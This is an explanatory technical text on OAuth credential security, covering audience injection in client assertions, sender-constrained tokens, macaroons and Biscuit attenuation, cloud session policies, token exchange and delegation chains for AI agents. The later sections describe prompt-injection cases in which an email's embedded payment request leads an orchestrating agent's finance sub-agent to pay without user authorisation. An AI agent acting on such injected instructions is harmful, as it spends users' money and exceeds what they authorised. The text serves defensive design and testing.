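| RFC 7521 and RFC 7523 | Client assertions | Update that tightens the audience rules |
| RFC 7522 | The same in SAML, an older format | No new applications may use it to authenticate clients |
| RFC 9126 | Pushed authorization requests | Update that requires the issuer identifier |
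| OpenID Connect | Signing in to applications | New version waiting, in May 2026, for the IETF's update |
| OpenID Federation | Trust among organizations | Changed in October 2024 |
| FAPI 2.0 | Banking, insurance and health services | Changed in December 2024 |
| CIBA | Approving a sign-in on another device | On the list for an update |

*CVE-2025-27371*, an entry in a database kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), also lists RFC 9101, on signed authorization requests, as possibly affected. The IETF authors dropped a planned update to RFC 9101 because the standard already recommended the right audience.

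FAPI 2.0 secures hundreds of millions of accounts, and Norway's national health platform had been vulnerable, according to *Audience Injection*, a University of Stuttgart press release (Gehrke, 2026). The OpenID Foundation's *Notice of a Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported no known compromises. In banking, the attacker would first have to register or take over a bank, according to *Progress Report on Handling an Actionable Security Vulnerability* (Jones, 2026). INCIBE's *CVE-2025-27370* rates the flaw in OpenID Connect as medium, 6.9 out of 10.

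### The issuer identifier as sole audience

The researchers reported the flaw privately on 20 September 2024. At an invitation-only meeting that November, editors of the affected standards compared three remedies, which Jones describes:

| Remedy | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Put the server's issuer identifier in "aud" | One identifier for each server, already in use in several newer standards | Some systems may have no issuer identifier |
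| Put the exact address of the request in "aud" | Works without an issuer identifier | Many identifiers for each server, and possibly no protection if servers share an address |
| Add a new claim for the address | No need to redefine "aud" | Duplicates the purpose of "aud" and requires changes to all the software |

They chose the issuer identifier. A client can verify it by fetching the server's published information from an address based on the identifier and checking that the two agree. In the example, the client would use the issuer, "attacker.com", as the audience, and the honest server would refuse the assertion. The client has no comparable way to verify a token endpoint, which may be any address the server publishes.

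*Updates to OAuth 2.0 JSON Web Token (JWT) Client Authentication* (Jones, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) turns this into two requirements. The client must use the authorization server's issuer identifier as the only audience, and the server must reject an assertion with any other audience or more than one. A second audience would bring back the flaw, because the older rules let a recipient accept a token if any value in the list matches. The paper also recommends a new type, "client-authentication+jwt", in the assertion's header. This type indicates that the client follows the new rules but doesn't prevent the attack.

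Würtele and colleagues insist that clients have to make the change, because updating only the honest server leaves an attack open. The attacker could publish "honest.com", the honest server's issuer identifier, as the malicious server's token endpoint. An old client would copy that value into the audience of its assertion, where it would match what a strict server requires. A strict server still helps, because rejecting its clients' old assertions forces them to update.

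The sources disagree about whether an updated client will work with older authorization servers. Jones and colleagues write that it will, but Würtele and colleagues have found some servers that accept only their token endpoint as the audience. A client that uses such a server should preferably have a different key for each authorization server, so that an assertion signed for the attacker fails the honest server's signature check. If it can't, it should use a different client ID at each server. If neither is possible, it should make sure that no two servers share both a client ID and a token endpoint.

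Some software vendors released fixes in December 2024, before the public notice of 25 February 2025. Updating the standards took longer. The IESG, the IETF's approving body, accepted the update as a Proposed Standard, and it went to the RFC Editor for publication on 4 May 2026. Jones, who had hoped for faster progress, counted 20 months since the report.

### Tying a token to its sender

Audience restriction doesn't stop a thief from using a stolen token at the service it was issued for, but tying the token to the client's key can. The authorization server records the key in the token, and the recipient requires proof that the sender holds that key. Lodderstedt and colleagues describe two methods in use for these sender-constrained tokens.

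The first method is mutual TLS. TLS encrypts web connections, and normally only the server presents a certificate. In mutual TLS, the client presents one too. The authorization server stores a fingerprint of the client's key with the token, and the resource server checks that fingerprint against the key used on the connection that delivers the token.

The second is Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP). For each request, the client signs a small proof that includes the request's address and sends it with the token. If the calendar service forwards the token and proof to the contacts service, the address in the proof won't match the address of the new request. DPoP works in the application rather than in the connection, so it also suits clients without a certificate.

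The two kinds of restriction overlap, but neither replaces the other:

| Misuse | Audience restriction | Sender constraint |
|---|---|---|
| The calendar service presents a client's token to the contacts service | Stopped | Stopped |
| A thief copies a token from the calendar service's logs and uses it there | Not stopped | Stopped |
| The client presents its own calendar token to the contacts service | Stopped | Not stopped |
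| A thief takes both the token and the client's key, then uses them at the calendar service | Not stopped | Not stopped |
| The client uses its own token at the right service for the wrong requester | Not stopped | Not stopped |

Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend using both, but acknowledge that a system's architecture or performance needs may rule them out. Audience restriction requires no cryptography in the client, but the client must get a separate token for each service. With mutual TLS, one token can work at several services, which is convenient but allows the third misuse in the table unless the services also check the audience.

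Sender constraint depends on the safety of the key. Malicious code in a browser, or a compromised client program, may be able to use the key. Keeping the key in secure hardware prevents an attacker from copying it, but not from using it while the client is online.

DPoP doesn't stop audience injection because the attacker impersonates the client before the authorization server issues the access token. The attacker can create a new key and send it with the token request, so the server ties the token to that key and the attacker can produce valid proofs. According to Jones, mutual TLS should prevent the attack if the honest server requires a certificate that matches the client ID, since the attacker lacks that certificate's private key. If the server uses the certificate only to bind tokens and still identifies clients by their assertions, the attacker could present a different certificate.

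### Negative tests

To test whether the contacts service checks a token's audience, the tester needs a token that is wrong only in its audience, because the service might refuse an ordinary calendar token for its scope. In a test system, the tester configures the authorization server to issue two tokens for the same user with the scope "contacts", one with the audience contacts.example.com and the other with cal.example.com. The contacts service must accept the first and refuse the second. If the system uses DPoP, the service must also refuse the first token when the tester signs the proof with a key other than the one the token is bound to.

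The tester then checks that the authorization server restricts tokens in normal operation. When a client requests a token for the calendar alone, the audience in the decoded token must identify only the calendar service. When a client requests a token for an unknown address, the server must return an error and no token.

To test for audience injection, the tester sets up a second authorization server and registers the client there with the same ID and key it uses at the honest server. The second server publishes the honest server's token endpoint as its own. The tester first confirms that the client can authenticate to the honest server, then has the client send a pushed authorization request to the second server and immediately forwards the assertion to the honest server, which must refuse it. The tester then repeats the attack with the honest server's issuer identifier in place of the token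 endpoint, and the server must refuse that assertion too.

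## Narrowing what a credential permits

A token can reach the right service and still permit much more than the task requires. Suppose Alder's owner wants a bookkeeping program to read the invoices that suppliers email. The mail service issues a token for the whole mailbox, so the program can also read letters from the bank, send messages in the owner's name and delete the archive. A thief who copies the token gets all of those powers, and anyone who can confuse the program may get them too.

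Attenuation means deriving a weaker credential from a stronger one. The derived credential must never permit a request that its parent does not permit. One way to guarantee this is to let holders add conditions but never remove any. If *P* is the set of requests the parent permits and *C* is the set that meets a new condition, the derived credential permits *P* ∩ *C*, which is always a subset of *P*.

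### Macaroons

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a credential for cloud services built on this principle. A macaroon is a bearer token to which any holder can add conditions, called caveats, without contacting the service that issued it. Macaroons rely on HMAC, a keyed hash function that takes a secret key and a message and returns a short value. Anyone with the key can recompute the value from the message, but nobody can work out the key from the value.

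The mail service begins with a secret root key, *K*, and a random identifier that lets it find *K* again. It calculates a signature from the two and gives the owner the identifier and the signature. At 14:00 the owner's software narrows this macaroon in three steps, each time using the current signature as the key for the next one:

| Step | Condition added | New signature | What the macaroon permits |
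|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | s0 = HMAC(*K*, identifier) | Anything in the mailbox |
| 1 | folder = invoices | s1 = HMAC(s0, "folder = invoices") | Anything in one folder |
| 2 | operation = read | s2 = HMAC(s1, "operation = read") | Reading that folder |
| 3 | time < 14:10 | s3 = HMAC(s2, "time < 14:10") | Reading that folder for ten minutes |

The bookkeeping program receives the identifier, the three conditions as readable text, and s3. The owner's software must keep the earlier signatures to itself. When the program asks for a message, the mail service repeats the calculation from the root key:

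```python
def verify(token, request):
    root_key = root_keys[token.identifier]
    signature = hmac_sha256(root_key, token.identifier)
    for condition in token.conditions:
        signature = hmac_sha256(signature, condition)
    require(equal(signature, token.signature))
    for condition in token.conditions:
        require(is_true(condition, request))
```

The first loop detects any change to the list of conditions. The second tests each condition against the request, using the service's own clock for the time.

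Suppose the program tries to keep reading after 14:10 by deleting the last condition. The service's calculation then ends at s2, but the program has only s3. To get s2, it would have to recover the key of an HMAC from its output. Changing "invoices" to "bank" also fails, because it alters every signature the service calculates from that point on.

The program can add a fourth condition, since s3 is the only key it needs to do so. But adding "time < 18:00" would not give it more time, because the earlier time limit still applies, and adding "folder = bank" would make the macaroon useless, because no request concerns both folders.

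Each holder can narrow the macaroon again before passing it on. In a prototype by Birgisson and colleagues, a storage service gave a photo-sharing site a macaroon that lasted a year. The site derived a 15-minute macaroon for a user's browser, and the browser derived a two-second one for an online image editor.

### Conditions that another service confirms

The mail service can check a folder name or the time itself, but some conditions depend on facts it doesn't have. Alder's owner may want the macaroon to work only while Bob, the bookkeeper, is signed in at auth.example.com. Macaroons handle this with a third-party condition:

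1. The owner's software chooses a random key, *r*.
2. It encrypts *r* and the statement "user = bob" so that only auth.example.com can read them.
3. It encrypts another copy of *r* with s3, the macaroon's current signature.
4. It adds both encrypted items to the macaroon as a fourth condition and calculates s4. Bob's program receives s4 but not s3.
5. Bob's program sends the first item to auth.example.com, which decrypts it and checks that Bob is signed in. It then issues a second macaroon, called a discharge, with *r* as the root key. It can add its own conditions, such as expiry after one minute.
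6. Bob's program sends both macaroons to the mail service.
7. The mail service recalculates the chain, reaches s3 along the way, uses it to decrypt *r*, and verifies the discharge with *r*.

Bob cannot forge the discharge, because he has neither s3 nor the key that auth.example.com uses. The mail service doesn't need any relationship with auth.example.com and never receives Bob's identity. The owner's software, however, must recognize auth.example.com and rely on it to identify people correctly.

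A dishonest service could keep a discharge that Bob sent it by mistake and use it with its own macaroon. To prevent this, Bob's program combines the discharge's signature with the main macaroon's before sending them, so that the discharge works only with that macaroon. Adriana López-Alt of New York University proved three versions of the design secure. Her proofs also showed that the encryption must detect tampering.

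### Biscuit

Only the service that issued a macaroon can verify it. Verification requires the root key, and anyone with the root key can make a macaroon without conditions. A company with forty services would have to trust them all with the key or have one service do every check.

Biscuit tokens avoid this by using public keys. The specification, *Biscuit, a bearer token with offline attenuation and decentralized verification*, describes a token as a series of signed blocks. The issuer signs the first block, which contains the holder's rights, and any service that knows the issuer's public key can verify it. The token also carries a new private key for signing the next block. To narrow the token, the holder adds a block of conditions, signs it with that key, and replaces the key with another for the next holder. A later holder can't remove the block because doing so would require the earlier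 key, which the token no longer contains.

Birgisson and colleagues had considered a public-key version and found it slow. On their server, computing an HMAC took 2.8 microseconds and generating an RSA key pair took 54,000, so one processor core could narrow at most 18 tokens a second. Biscuit uses Ed25519, a newer signature scheme with much faster key generation, so public-key narrowing is now faster than those figures suggest.

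The two designs also express conditions differently. A macaroon condition is a string of bytes, and Clever Cloud's *Biscuit, the foundation for your authorization systems* (2021) complains that every user must design a way to encode and test it. Clever Cloud, the hosting company that introduced Biscuit, chose a logic language based on Datalog, which works with facts and rules. The mailbox conditions look like this:

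```
check if folder("invoices");
check if operation("read");
check if time($now), $now < 2026-12-05T14:10:00Z;
```

The mail service supplies the facts about each request, such as which folder it concerns. By default, the service's rules use only these facts and those in the first block, so a dishonest holder can't gain access to the bank folder by adding a block that asserts a right to it. Checks in earlier blocks also ignore facts from added blocks, so the holder can't satisfy "operation("read")" by adding that fact when making a request to delete. Developers can override these defaults to trust facts from other blocks, but each exception needs careful review.

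In *Eclipse Biscuit*, Delafargue (2024) proposed moving the Biscuit project to the Eclipse Foundation, which hosts open-source software. The foundation lists a major release in June 2025 and a progress review in July 2026.

### Session policies on AWS

The large cloud providers have their own ways to narrow a credential. On AWS, a program that assumes a role can send a session policy with the request. The resulting credentials permit only what both the role's permissions policy and the session policy allow.

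AWS's *Permissions for AssumeRole, AssumeRoleWithSAML, and AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity* gives an example with a storage bucket called productionapp. The role may list, read, write and delete its files, and the session policy leaves out deletion. The last row of this table adds a permission that is in the session policy but not in the role's:

| Action | Role's permissions policy | Session policy | Resulting session |
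|---|---|---|---|
| List files in productionapp | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Read files in productionapp | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Write files in productionapp | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Delete files in productionapp | Allowed | Not allowed | **Refused** |
| Read files in another bucket | Not allowed | Allowed | **Refused** |

This makes one role usable for many narrower purposes. If the invoicing service from the earlier trace kept its shops' files in S3, its server could send this policy whenever it worked for Alder:

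```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::shop-files/alder/*",
    "Action": "s3:GetObject",
    "Effect": "Allow"
  }]
}
```

The intersection has an exception, which involves the policies that owners attach to buckets. Let *I* be what the role's permissions policy allows, *S* what the session policy allows, and *B* what the bucket's policy allows. AWS gives different results depending on whom the bucket's policy names:

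| The bucket's policy names | What the session may do |
|---|---|
| The role | (*S* ∩ *I*) ∪ (*S* ∩ *B*) |
| The individual session | (*S* ∩ *I*) ∪ *B* |

In the second case, the session policy doesn't limit *B*. If the shop-files bucket had a policy that let the server's session read every folder, the session policy for Alder would have no effect on reading. An explicit denial in any of these policies still overrides permission from the others. An engineer who relies on session policies should therefore search bucket policies for the names of individual sessions.

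A session policy also narrows the role's permissions without limiting them to those the caller already has, so a program with few permissions can still gain more if it is allowed to assume a powerful role.

### Google's access boundaries

Google Cloud's equivalent is the Credential Access Boundary, which *Credential Access Boundaries overview* describes as a list of up to ten rules. Each rule names a storage bucket and the maximum permissions the token can have there, and can add a condition on file names. Google applies the rules when a program exchanges an ordinary access token for a narrower one. As on AWS, the boundary can only remove permissions, so the token can do only what the account behind it is already allowed to do.

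A condition for Alder's folder would be:

```
resource.name.startsWith('projects/_/buckets/shop-files/objects/alder/')
```

Without the final slash, the condition would also match a folder called "alder-fake". This is the same mistake that exposes AWS roles to strangers' repositories. One of Google's examples stops at "customer-a", which would also match "customer-ab".

With the slash, the condition still fails when a program lists the folder's files, because the resource in a listing request is the bucket, whose name doesn't begin with the path to the folder. Google's remedy is a second test, on the prefix the program used to filter the list. The failure is safe, because it only refuses a legitimate request, but a developer in a hurry might fix it by removing the condition.

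Boundaries work only for Cloud Storage. For other services, Google Cloud's *Create a downscoped short-lived credential* suggests creating several service accounts with different roles.

The same guide describes two ways to make the exchange. A program called a token broker can ask Google for each narrower token, or it can obtain cryptographic material that lets it make them itself for a set time, such as an hour. Google recommends the second because the broker doesn't have to contact the server for each token. Macaroons also avoid this contact, but in Google's system only the broker has the material for narrowing tokens. A program that receives a narrowed token can't narrow it again for somebody else, since Google allows only one boundary per credential.

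| | Who can narrow it | Contact with the issuer | Who can verify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macaroon | Any holder | None | The issuing service |
| Biscuit | Any holder, unless a previous holder sealed it | None | Anyone with the issuer's public key |
| AWS session policy | The program that starts the session | For every session | AWS |
| Google access boundary | The token broker | For every token, or once per period | Google Cloud Storage |

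The difference matters most when a task passes through several programs. With a macaroon or Biscuit, the bookkeeping program could give a currency converter access to only one invoice. On AWS, the bookkeeping program would have to start another session, which requires a role it is allowed to assume. Without such a role, the easiest option is to pass on its own credentials.

Like Hardy's capabilities, macaroons and Biscuits let holders pass on part of their authority. But Birgisson and colleagues call macaroons credentials rather than capabilities, because holding one is not enough to gain access. The holder must also meet its conditions, and the service may make further checks, such as whether the person who shared a file still owns it.

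### From scopes to single actions

OAuth has a basic form of attenuation, because a client that refreshes a token can ask for fewer scopes than the user approved. But scopes are usually coarse. A scope such as "mail.read" has no standard place for a folder name, and it applies to every message the user has or later receives.

Birgisson and colleagues compared OAuth and macaroons for their image editor, which needed one photo for a few seconds. Strict use of OAuth would require a separate token and a series of browser redirects for every image. They argued that in practice the editor would probably get read access to all the user's photos for an hour or more. With macaroons, the browser got a link and a token for one image in 5.0 milliseconds on average. They measured the timing but only predicted that developers would use a broad OAuth token, so the comparison doesn't establish how much unused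 authority real applications hold.

Part of the problem is scope design. A service with a single "mail" scope forces the bookkeeping program to ask for permission to send and delete mail, even if its developers want it only to read mail. Separate scopes for reading, sending and deleting would fix that, but a separate scope for every folder or message would soon be unmanageable.

An IETF standard, RFC 9396, gives clients a way to be more specific. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, contrast read access to a user's profile, which a scope can express, with permission to transfer 45 euros to a particular merchant, which it can't. Their standard adds a parameter called "authorization_details", which contains a list of structured requests. The bookkeeping program could use it to ask for one action on one message:

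```json
{
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "mail_message",
    "identifier": "invoice-2291",
    "actions": ["read"],
    "locations": ["https://mail.example.com/"]
  }]
}
```

The "type" field determines which other fields the request may contain and what they mean. The authorization server shows the request to the user and, after approval, makes the details available to the mail service, often by including them in the token. The mail service then has to enforce them. The authorization server must refuse any request with an unknown type or field. It must also tell the client which details it granted, whereas the standard for the resource parameter has no such requirement.

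Each request in the list covers every combination of the values in its fields. A request to "read" and "write" a customer's "contacts" and "photos" therefore covers all four pairings, like the token with two audiences and two scopes. A client that wants only to read contacts and write photos must put two separate requests in the list.

Combining the new parameter with scopes is also risky. The standard leaves the rules for combining them to each API, so a token with the scope "mail" and details for one message might still give access to the whole mailbox. Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend that an API use only one of the two.

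The standard also has no general way to tell whether one request is for less access than another. If "write" includes reading in a particular API, a client that has "write" can safely receive "read", but if the two are independent, exchanging "write" for "read" would add a permission. The authorization server therefore needs separate code for each type to enforce attenuation. Macaroons don't have this difficulty because each new condition applies in addition to the old ones, so nobody has to compare two sets of permissions.

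### What narrowing costs

**Revocation.** A mail service has no record of the macaroons people derive from the one it issued, so it can't list them or cancel one by name. If it uses a separate root key for each original macaroon, deleting a key cancels that macaroon and everything derived from it. For finer control, a holder can add a third-party condition that requires a fresh discharge from a revocation service. If discharges last one minute, access ends within a minute after the revocation service stops issuing them, but nobody can use the macaroon when that service is down.

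Biscuit identifies each block by its signature, so a service can refuse any token that contains a particular block. This revokes the tokens derived from that block and leaves the others working. But *Crate biscuit_auth*, the documentation of a Biscuit software library, lists revocation as a non-goal, so each company has to distribute its own list of revoked blocks.

Verifying each condition adds a hash and a test to every request. The delay is small for macaroons. In Birgisson and colleagues' prototype, checking a macaroon with four conditions added an average of 470 microseconds to a request, and discharging a third-party condition inside the browser added three milliseconds. A discharge from a distant server would take longer. Narrow tokens also require issuing more tokens, which is why Google prefers to let brokers make their own.

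A condition protects nothing unless the service understands it. The safe response to an unfamiliar condition is to refuse the request, and macaroon verification does this by requiring every condition to be among those the service has found to be true. A holder can therefore use only conditions that the service's developers have provided for. In slides on macaroons, Madden (2024) gives the lack of a standard as a reason to avoid them. He also describes reducing the problem by using familiar OAuth fields, such as scope, audience and expiry, as the conditions. If several expiry times appear, the earliest applies.

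RFC 9396 has a similar weakness. It gives clients no way to discover what a type means, so developers have to agree on this beforehand (Zehavi, 2026). Zehavi's draft, *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, would let authorization servers publish descriptions of their types.

What a credential permits can also change after it is issued. Birgisson and colleagues consider a storage service that only allows reading and later adds deletion. Earlier macaroons weren't restricted to reading, so they would now permit deletion too. The service can avoid this by allowing deletion only when a macaroon explicitly permits it. For the same reason, "operation = read" is a safer condition than "operation is not write", which would permit every other operation the service adds later.

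**Knowing what the task needs.** The bookkeeping program may open an invoice and find that it refers to a contract in another folder. A token for one folder would not let it open the contract. After enough of these failures, a developer will be tempted to request access to the whole mailbox.

Lodderstedt and colleagues partly solve this for cases where the user can choose. A client can ask to read a medical record without knowing its number, and the user selects the record while approving the request. The authorization server then adds the number to the details. For tasks whose needs become clear later, Zehavi's draft lets a service report which details were insufficient so that the client can ask for more. Each additional request may interrupt the user, though, and people who see many approval pages may stop reading them.

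### What a narrower deputy can still get wrong

The invoicing server's original key opened every shop's folder. Under a session policy for Alder, S3 denies access to birch/signature.png, even if Alder's clerk types that path. The attack from the trace now fails only because the server wrote "alder" into the policy from its own record of who had signed in. If the server took the folder's name from the path instead, a request for birch/signature.png would produce a session for Birch's folder, and the signature would appear as before.

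Confusion is still possible inside Alder's folder. Suppose the owner keeps a scan of staff salaries at alder/salaries.png, which the clerk isn't allowed to see. If the clerk types that path as the logo, the session covers it and the salaries appear on the PDF. Hardy's warning about the statistics file applies here too. A narrower policy could exclude the salaries, but only if somebody knew that the clerk was asking and what the clerk was allowed to read.

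Narrow credentials can even give a program an extra decision to make. A bookkeeping program that works for both Alder and Birch might hold one macaroon for Alder's mailbox and another for Birch's. Both are valid and neither is too broad, but the program has to choose the right one for each request.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) makes a stronger claim for attenuation. Its proposed system gives an agent only the authority that everyone in its chain of delegation shares, and Tallam writes that this forecloses the confused deputy problem. The restriction does stop a requester in the chain from gaining authority through the agent, but the person who causes the confusion may be outside the chain. A supplier whose email contains instructions for the bookkeeping program has delegated nothing to it, so the supplier's lack of authority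 doesn't reduce the program's. Tallam's account of prompt injection reflects this limit. It says the system blocks an injected instruction that needs authority the chain lacks, so an instruction within the owner's authority would pass this check.

Attenuation protects more when the requester supplies the credential. If the clerk's own software derived a token for one logo and the server used only that token to fetch it, the clerk could not obtain the salaries through the server, because the clerk has no token from which to derive access to them.

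### Negative tests

For the macaroon, the tester puts messages in the invoices and bank folders and obtains a whole-mailbox macaroon that lasts an hour. The tester confirms that it can read and delete messages in both folders, then derives the ten-minute macaroon and confirms that it can read an invoice. The mail service must refuse each of these requests made with the derived macaroon:

- reading a message in the bank folder;
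- deleting an invoice;
- reading an invoice after ten minutes, while the original macaroon still works;
- reading an invoice after ten minutes with the time condition removed and the signature unchanged;
- reading an invoice within the ten minutes after the tester has correctly added a condition that the service doesn't recognize.

For AWS, the tester confirms that the server's role can read a file in Birch's folder. The tester then starts a session with the policy for Alder, under the session name that the server normally uses, and requests the same file. S3 must refuse the request. The test needs the normal name to detect any bucket policy that grants that session access by name, because such a policy would bypass the restriction.

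To check support for RFC 9396, the tester approves a request to read one message, then uses the refresh token to ask for permission to delete that message. The authorization server must return an error and no token.

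## Passing a user's authority through services and agents

A program that receives a credential often has to call another program. When Alder's clerk opens the March invoices in a browser, a front end receives the request and calls a billing service, which calls a database. The database communicates only with the billing service, but whether it should return the invoices depends on the clerk's authority.

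### What a middle service can send

| What the billing service sends | Whose permission the database can check | Whom the database's log names |
|---|---|---|
| Its own credential | The billing service's | The billing service |
| The clerk's token, unchanged | The clerk's | The clerk |
| A new token that records both | Both | Both |

If the billing service uses its own credential, which opens every shop's invoices, only the service's code stops the clerk from getting Birch's invoices. If a hundred invoices later disappear, the database's log attributes every deletion to the billing service, and an investigator has to compare times with other logs to find the person responsible. Using the service's own credential suits work that no user requested, such as a nightly backup.

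Forwarding the clerk's token lets the database check the clerk's permissions, but the authorization server issued that token for the front end. The database would have to ignore the token's audience, or the authorization server would have to issue tokens with an audience that covers all three services. Either way, the front end could send the token straight to the database and bypass the billing service's rules, such as hiding disputed invoices. The log would name the clerk but not the services in between. Forwarding a token this way is called token passthrough, and the Model Context Protocol forbids it.

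A new token can name both the clerk and the billing service, and work only at the database. However, the billing service has to make an extra request to the authorization server before each onward call.

### Token exchange

The request for such a token follows an IETF standard from 2020, RFC 8693. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define two tokens that a service can submit. The subject token identifies the party for whom the service is acting, and the actor token identifies the party that will use the new token. For the clerk's request, the exchange works like this:

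1. The browser sends the front end the clerk's access token.
2. The front end authenticates to the authorization server. It submits the clerk's token as the subject token and its own token as the actor token, names the billing service as the resource and asks for the scope "invoices.read".
3. The authorization server validates both tokens, checks that the front end may act for the clerk, and issues a token for the billing service.
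4. The front end calls the billing service with the new token.
5. The billing service makes the same kind of exchange to get a token for the database.

The three access tokens contain these claims:

| Claim | Clerk to front end | Front end to billing service | Billing service to database |
|---|---|---|---|
| aud | frontend.example.com | billing.example.com | database.example.com |
| sub | clerk-17 | clerk-17 | clerk-17 |
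| scope | invoices.read invoices.write | invoices.read | invoices.read |
| may_act | frontend.example.com | billing.example.com | None |
| act | None | frontend.example.com | billing.example.com, with frontend.example.com inside it |

Decoded, with its expiry time left out, the last token is:

```json
{
  "iss": "as.example.com",
  "aud": "database.example.com",
  "sub": "clerk-17",
  "scope": "invoices.read",
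  "act": {
    "sub": "billing.example.com",
    "act": {"sub": "frontend.example.com"}
  }
}
```

The "act" claim records who is acting for the clerk now, and each nested "act" records an earlier actor. The "may_act" claim names a party that is allowed to become the actor. If a photo service obtained the clerk's first token and tried to exchange it, the authorization server could refuse because "may_act" names only the front end.

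Jones and colleagues require the database to decide only from the token's main claims and the current actor, with the nested actors included for information. The database can therefore refuse a request if the clerk lacks access to the invoices or if the caller isn't the billing service, but it must not refuse because of the front end. A company that distrusts some front ends has to exclude them at the authorization server, before the server issues the next token.

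In this arrangement, called delegation, the billing service keeps its own identity while it represents the clerk. In impersonation, the new token has the clerk as its subject and no actor, so the database treats the billing service as the clerk. This may suit an older database that doesn't support "act", but its log no longer shows that a service was involved. In the standard's examples, a request without an actor token leads to impersonation. Sending an actor token doesn't guarantee delegation, because the authorization server decides whether to record the actor.

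The standard leaves much of the protection to that server. As Tallam points out, token exchange doesn't itself prevent a client from requesting and receiving scopes that an intermediary lacked, so the server needs a rule against this. It should also make services authenticate, because otherwise a thief could trade one stolen token for tokens that work elsewhere. The old token remains valid after an exchange, and cancelling it may not cancel the new one. Short lifetimes limit this problem, and the token in the standard's main example lasts one minute.

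The exchange also doesn't help if the billing service has a second credential that gives access to every row, perhaps for nightly jobs, and mistakenly uses it for the clerk's request.

### One token for a whole transaction

A single click may set off calls to dozens of services, each needing another exchange. Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman (2026), in *Transaction Tokens*, propose exchanging the user's token once, at the entrance to a company's systems. Every service behind the entrance then passes on the same transaction token unchanged. In their example, a customer buys 100 shares in Microsoft. With its lines in a different order and some details left out, the token is:

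```json
{
  "sub": "d084sdrt234fsaw34tr23t",
  "scope": "trade.stocks",
  "tctx": {"quantity": "100", "ticker": "MSFT", "action": "BUY"},
  "txn": "97053963-771d-49cc-a4e3-20aad399c312",
  "aud": "trust-domain.example",
  "req_wl": "apigateway.trust-domain.example",
  "exp": 1686536586,
  "iat": 1686536226
}
```

The "tctx" field holds details that must stay the same throughout the transaction. A compromised service in the middle can't raise the quantity to 10,000, because the signature would no longer match. The "txn" value identifies the transaction, so an investigator can find the purchase in every service's log. This token lasts six minutes.

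The token's audience is a trust domain, a group of systems under common security controls, so any service in the group can present the token to any other. This limits the token's use much less than a separate audience for each recipient would. The recorded details partly make up for this, but only if each service compares them with the request. Tulshibagwale and colleagues require a recipient to check the signature, audience and expiry, and leave the rest of the decision to the recipient. A recipient can also store "txn" values and reject repeats, although this is hard when several copies of a service run without shared memory.

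The service that issues transaction tokens must not grant a wider scope than the user's original token had, and must refuse the request if it can't determine that scope. It may later replace a transaction token with a narrower one, but it can't change the subject, the audience or the transaction's identifier.

A nightly job may not have a user's token to exchange. The draft lets the job name the user in a statement it signs itself, or even in an unsigned one. The issuing service authenticates the job, but it also needs its own policy on which users each job may name, because otherwise a compromised job could act as any user.

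The draft, whose revision 11 is dated 30 July 2026, is not yet a standard. The IETF's OAuth working group has reached consensus on it and aims to send it to the IESG in December.

### Access across applications

Transaction tokens stop at the edge of a trust domain. If the invoicing application needs the clerk's calendar, which another company hosts, it needs a token from that company's authorization server. Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, cover the case where both applications use the same identity provider for sign-in:

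1. The clerk signs in to the invoicing application through Alder's identity provider, and the application receives a signed statement of who the clerk is.
2. The application exchanges this statement at the identity provider for a grant addressed to the calendar's authorization server.
3. The calendar's authorization server already trusts the identity provider for sign-in, so it can accept the grant and issue an access token for the calendar.

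The connection runs through Alder's identity provider, so Alder can refuse to link two applications in one place. The calendar's own server still determines what the access token permits. This method, also called Cross-App Access, is a working-group draft too, with revision 04 dated 21 May 2026.

These drafts provide components that agents can use, but there is less agreement on how to label an agent. Raut (2026), in *Transaction Tokens For Agents*, proposes using the existing "act" and "sub" claims without any new type of token. In an earlier version, also posted as an IETF draft, the subject is the agent itself when it works independently of a user. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, notes that existing specifications have no consistent way to represent actors across grants, access tokens and transaction tokens, or to mark each actor's type. Both are individual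 proposals.

### An orchestrating agent and a sub-agent

Suppose an orchestrating agent replaces the front end, and a sub-agent replaces the billing service. The clerk asks for a report on late payments, and the orchestrator tells the sub-agent to read the invoices. The tokens can look the same as before, with the agents as actors. But the front end's code always requested "invoices.read" for this page, while the orchestrator has to infer from the clerk's request what access the sub-agent needs, and it may infer wrongly or be manipulated by a prompt injection.

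*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) shows how the user's limits can be lost when one agent delegates to another. A user asks an orchestrator to summarize the invoices in an inbox, and one email contains text that requests a payment. The orchestrator passes this request to a finance sub-agent without specifying that the task was read-only, and the sub-agent makes the payment with a valid credential. The payment service has authenticated its caller, but nothing in the request shows that a stranger's email prompted it or that the user never authorized a payment.

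An instruction such as "triage these tickets" doesn't include a list of permitted actions that a computer could check. Surapani and colleagues say the system needs an explicit record of the operations, objects, recipients, time limit and further delegation that the user allows. Writing a record that is both precise and understandable to the user remains an open problem.

### The intersection of everyone's authority

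Tallam's limit, the authority that everyone in the chain of delegation shares, doesn't depend on the orchestrator's judgement. If *K₀* is the user's set of permissions, and *K₁* to *Kₙ* are those of the agents that follow, the effective authority is:

*K\** = *K₀* ∩ *K₁* ∩ … ∩ *Kₙ*

Here is the calculation for Alder's clerk and two agents that already have permissions of their own:

| Permission | Clerk | Orchestrator | Sub-agent | Effective authority |
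|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read invoices | Yes | Yes | Yes | **Allowed** |
| Edit invoices | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
| Read salaries | No | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| Send email | Yes | No | Yes | Refused |

Both agents can read the salaries, but the clerk can't, so neither agent may read them for the clerk. An agent that did would be a confused deputy. If every participant had passed on only part of the permissions it received, the sub-agent's permissions would already equal the intersection. Calculating the intersection matters because agents often have standing permissions from other work.

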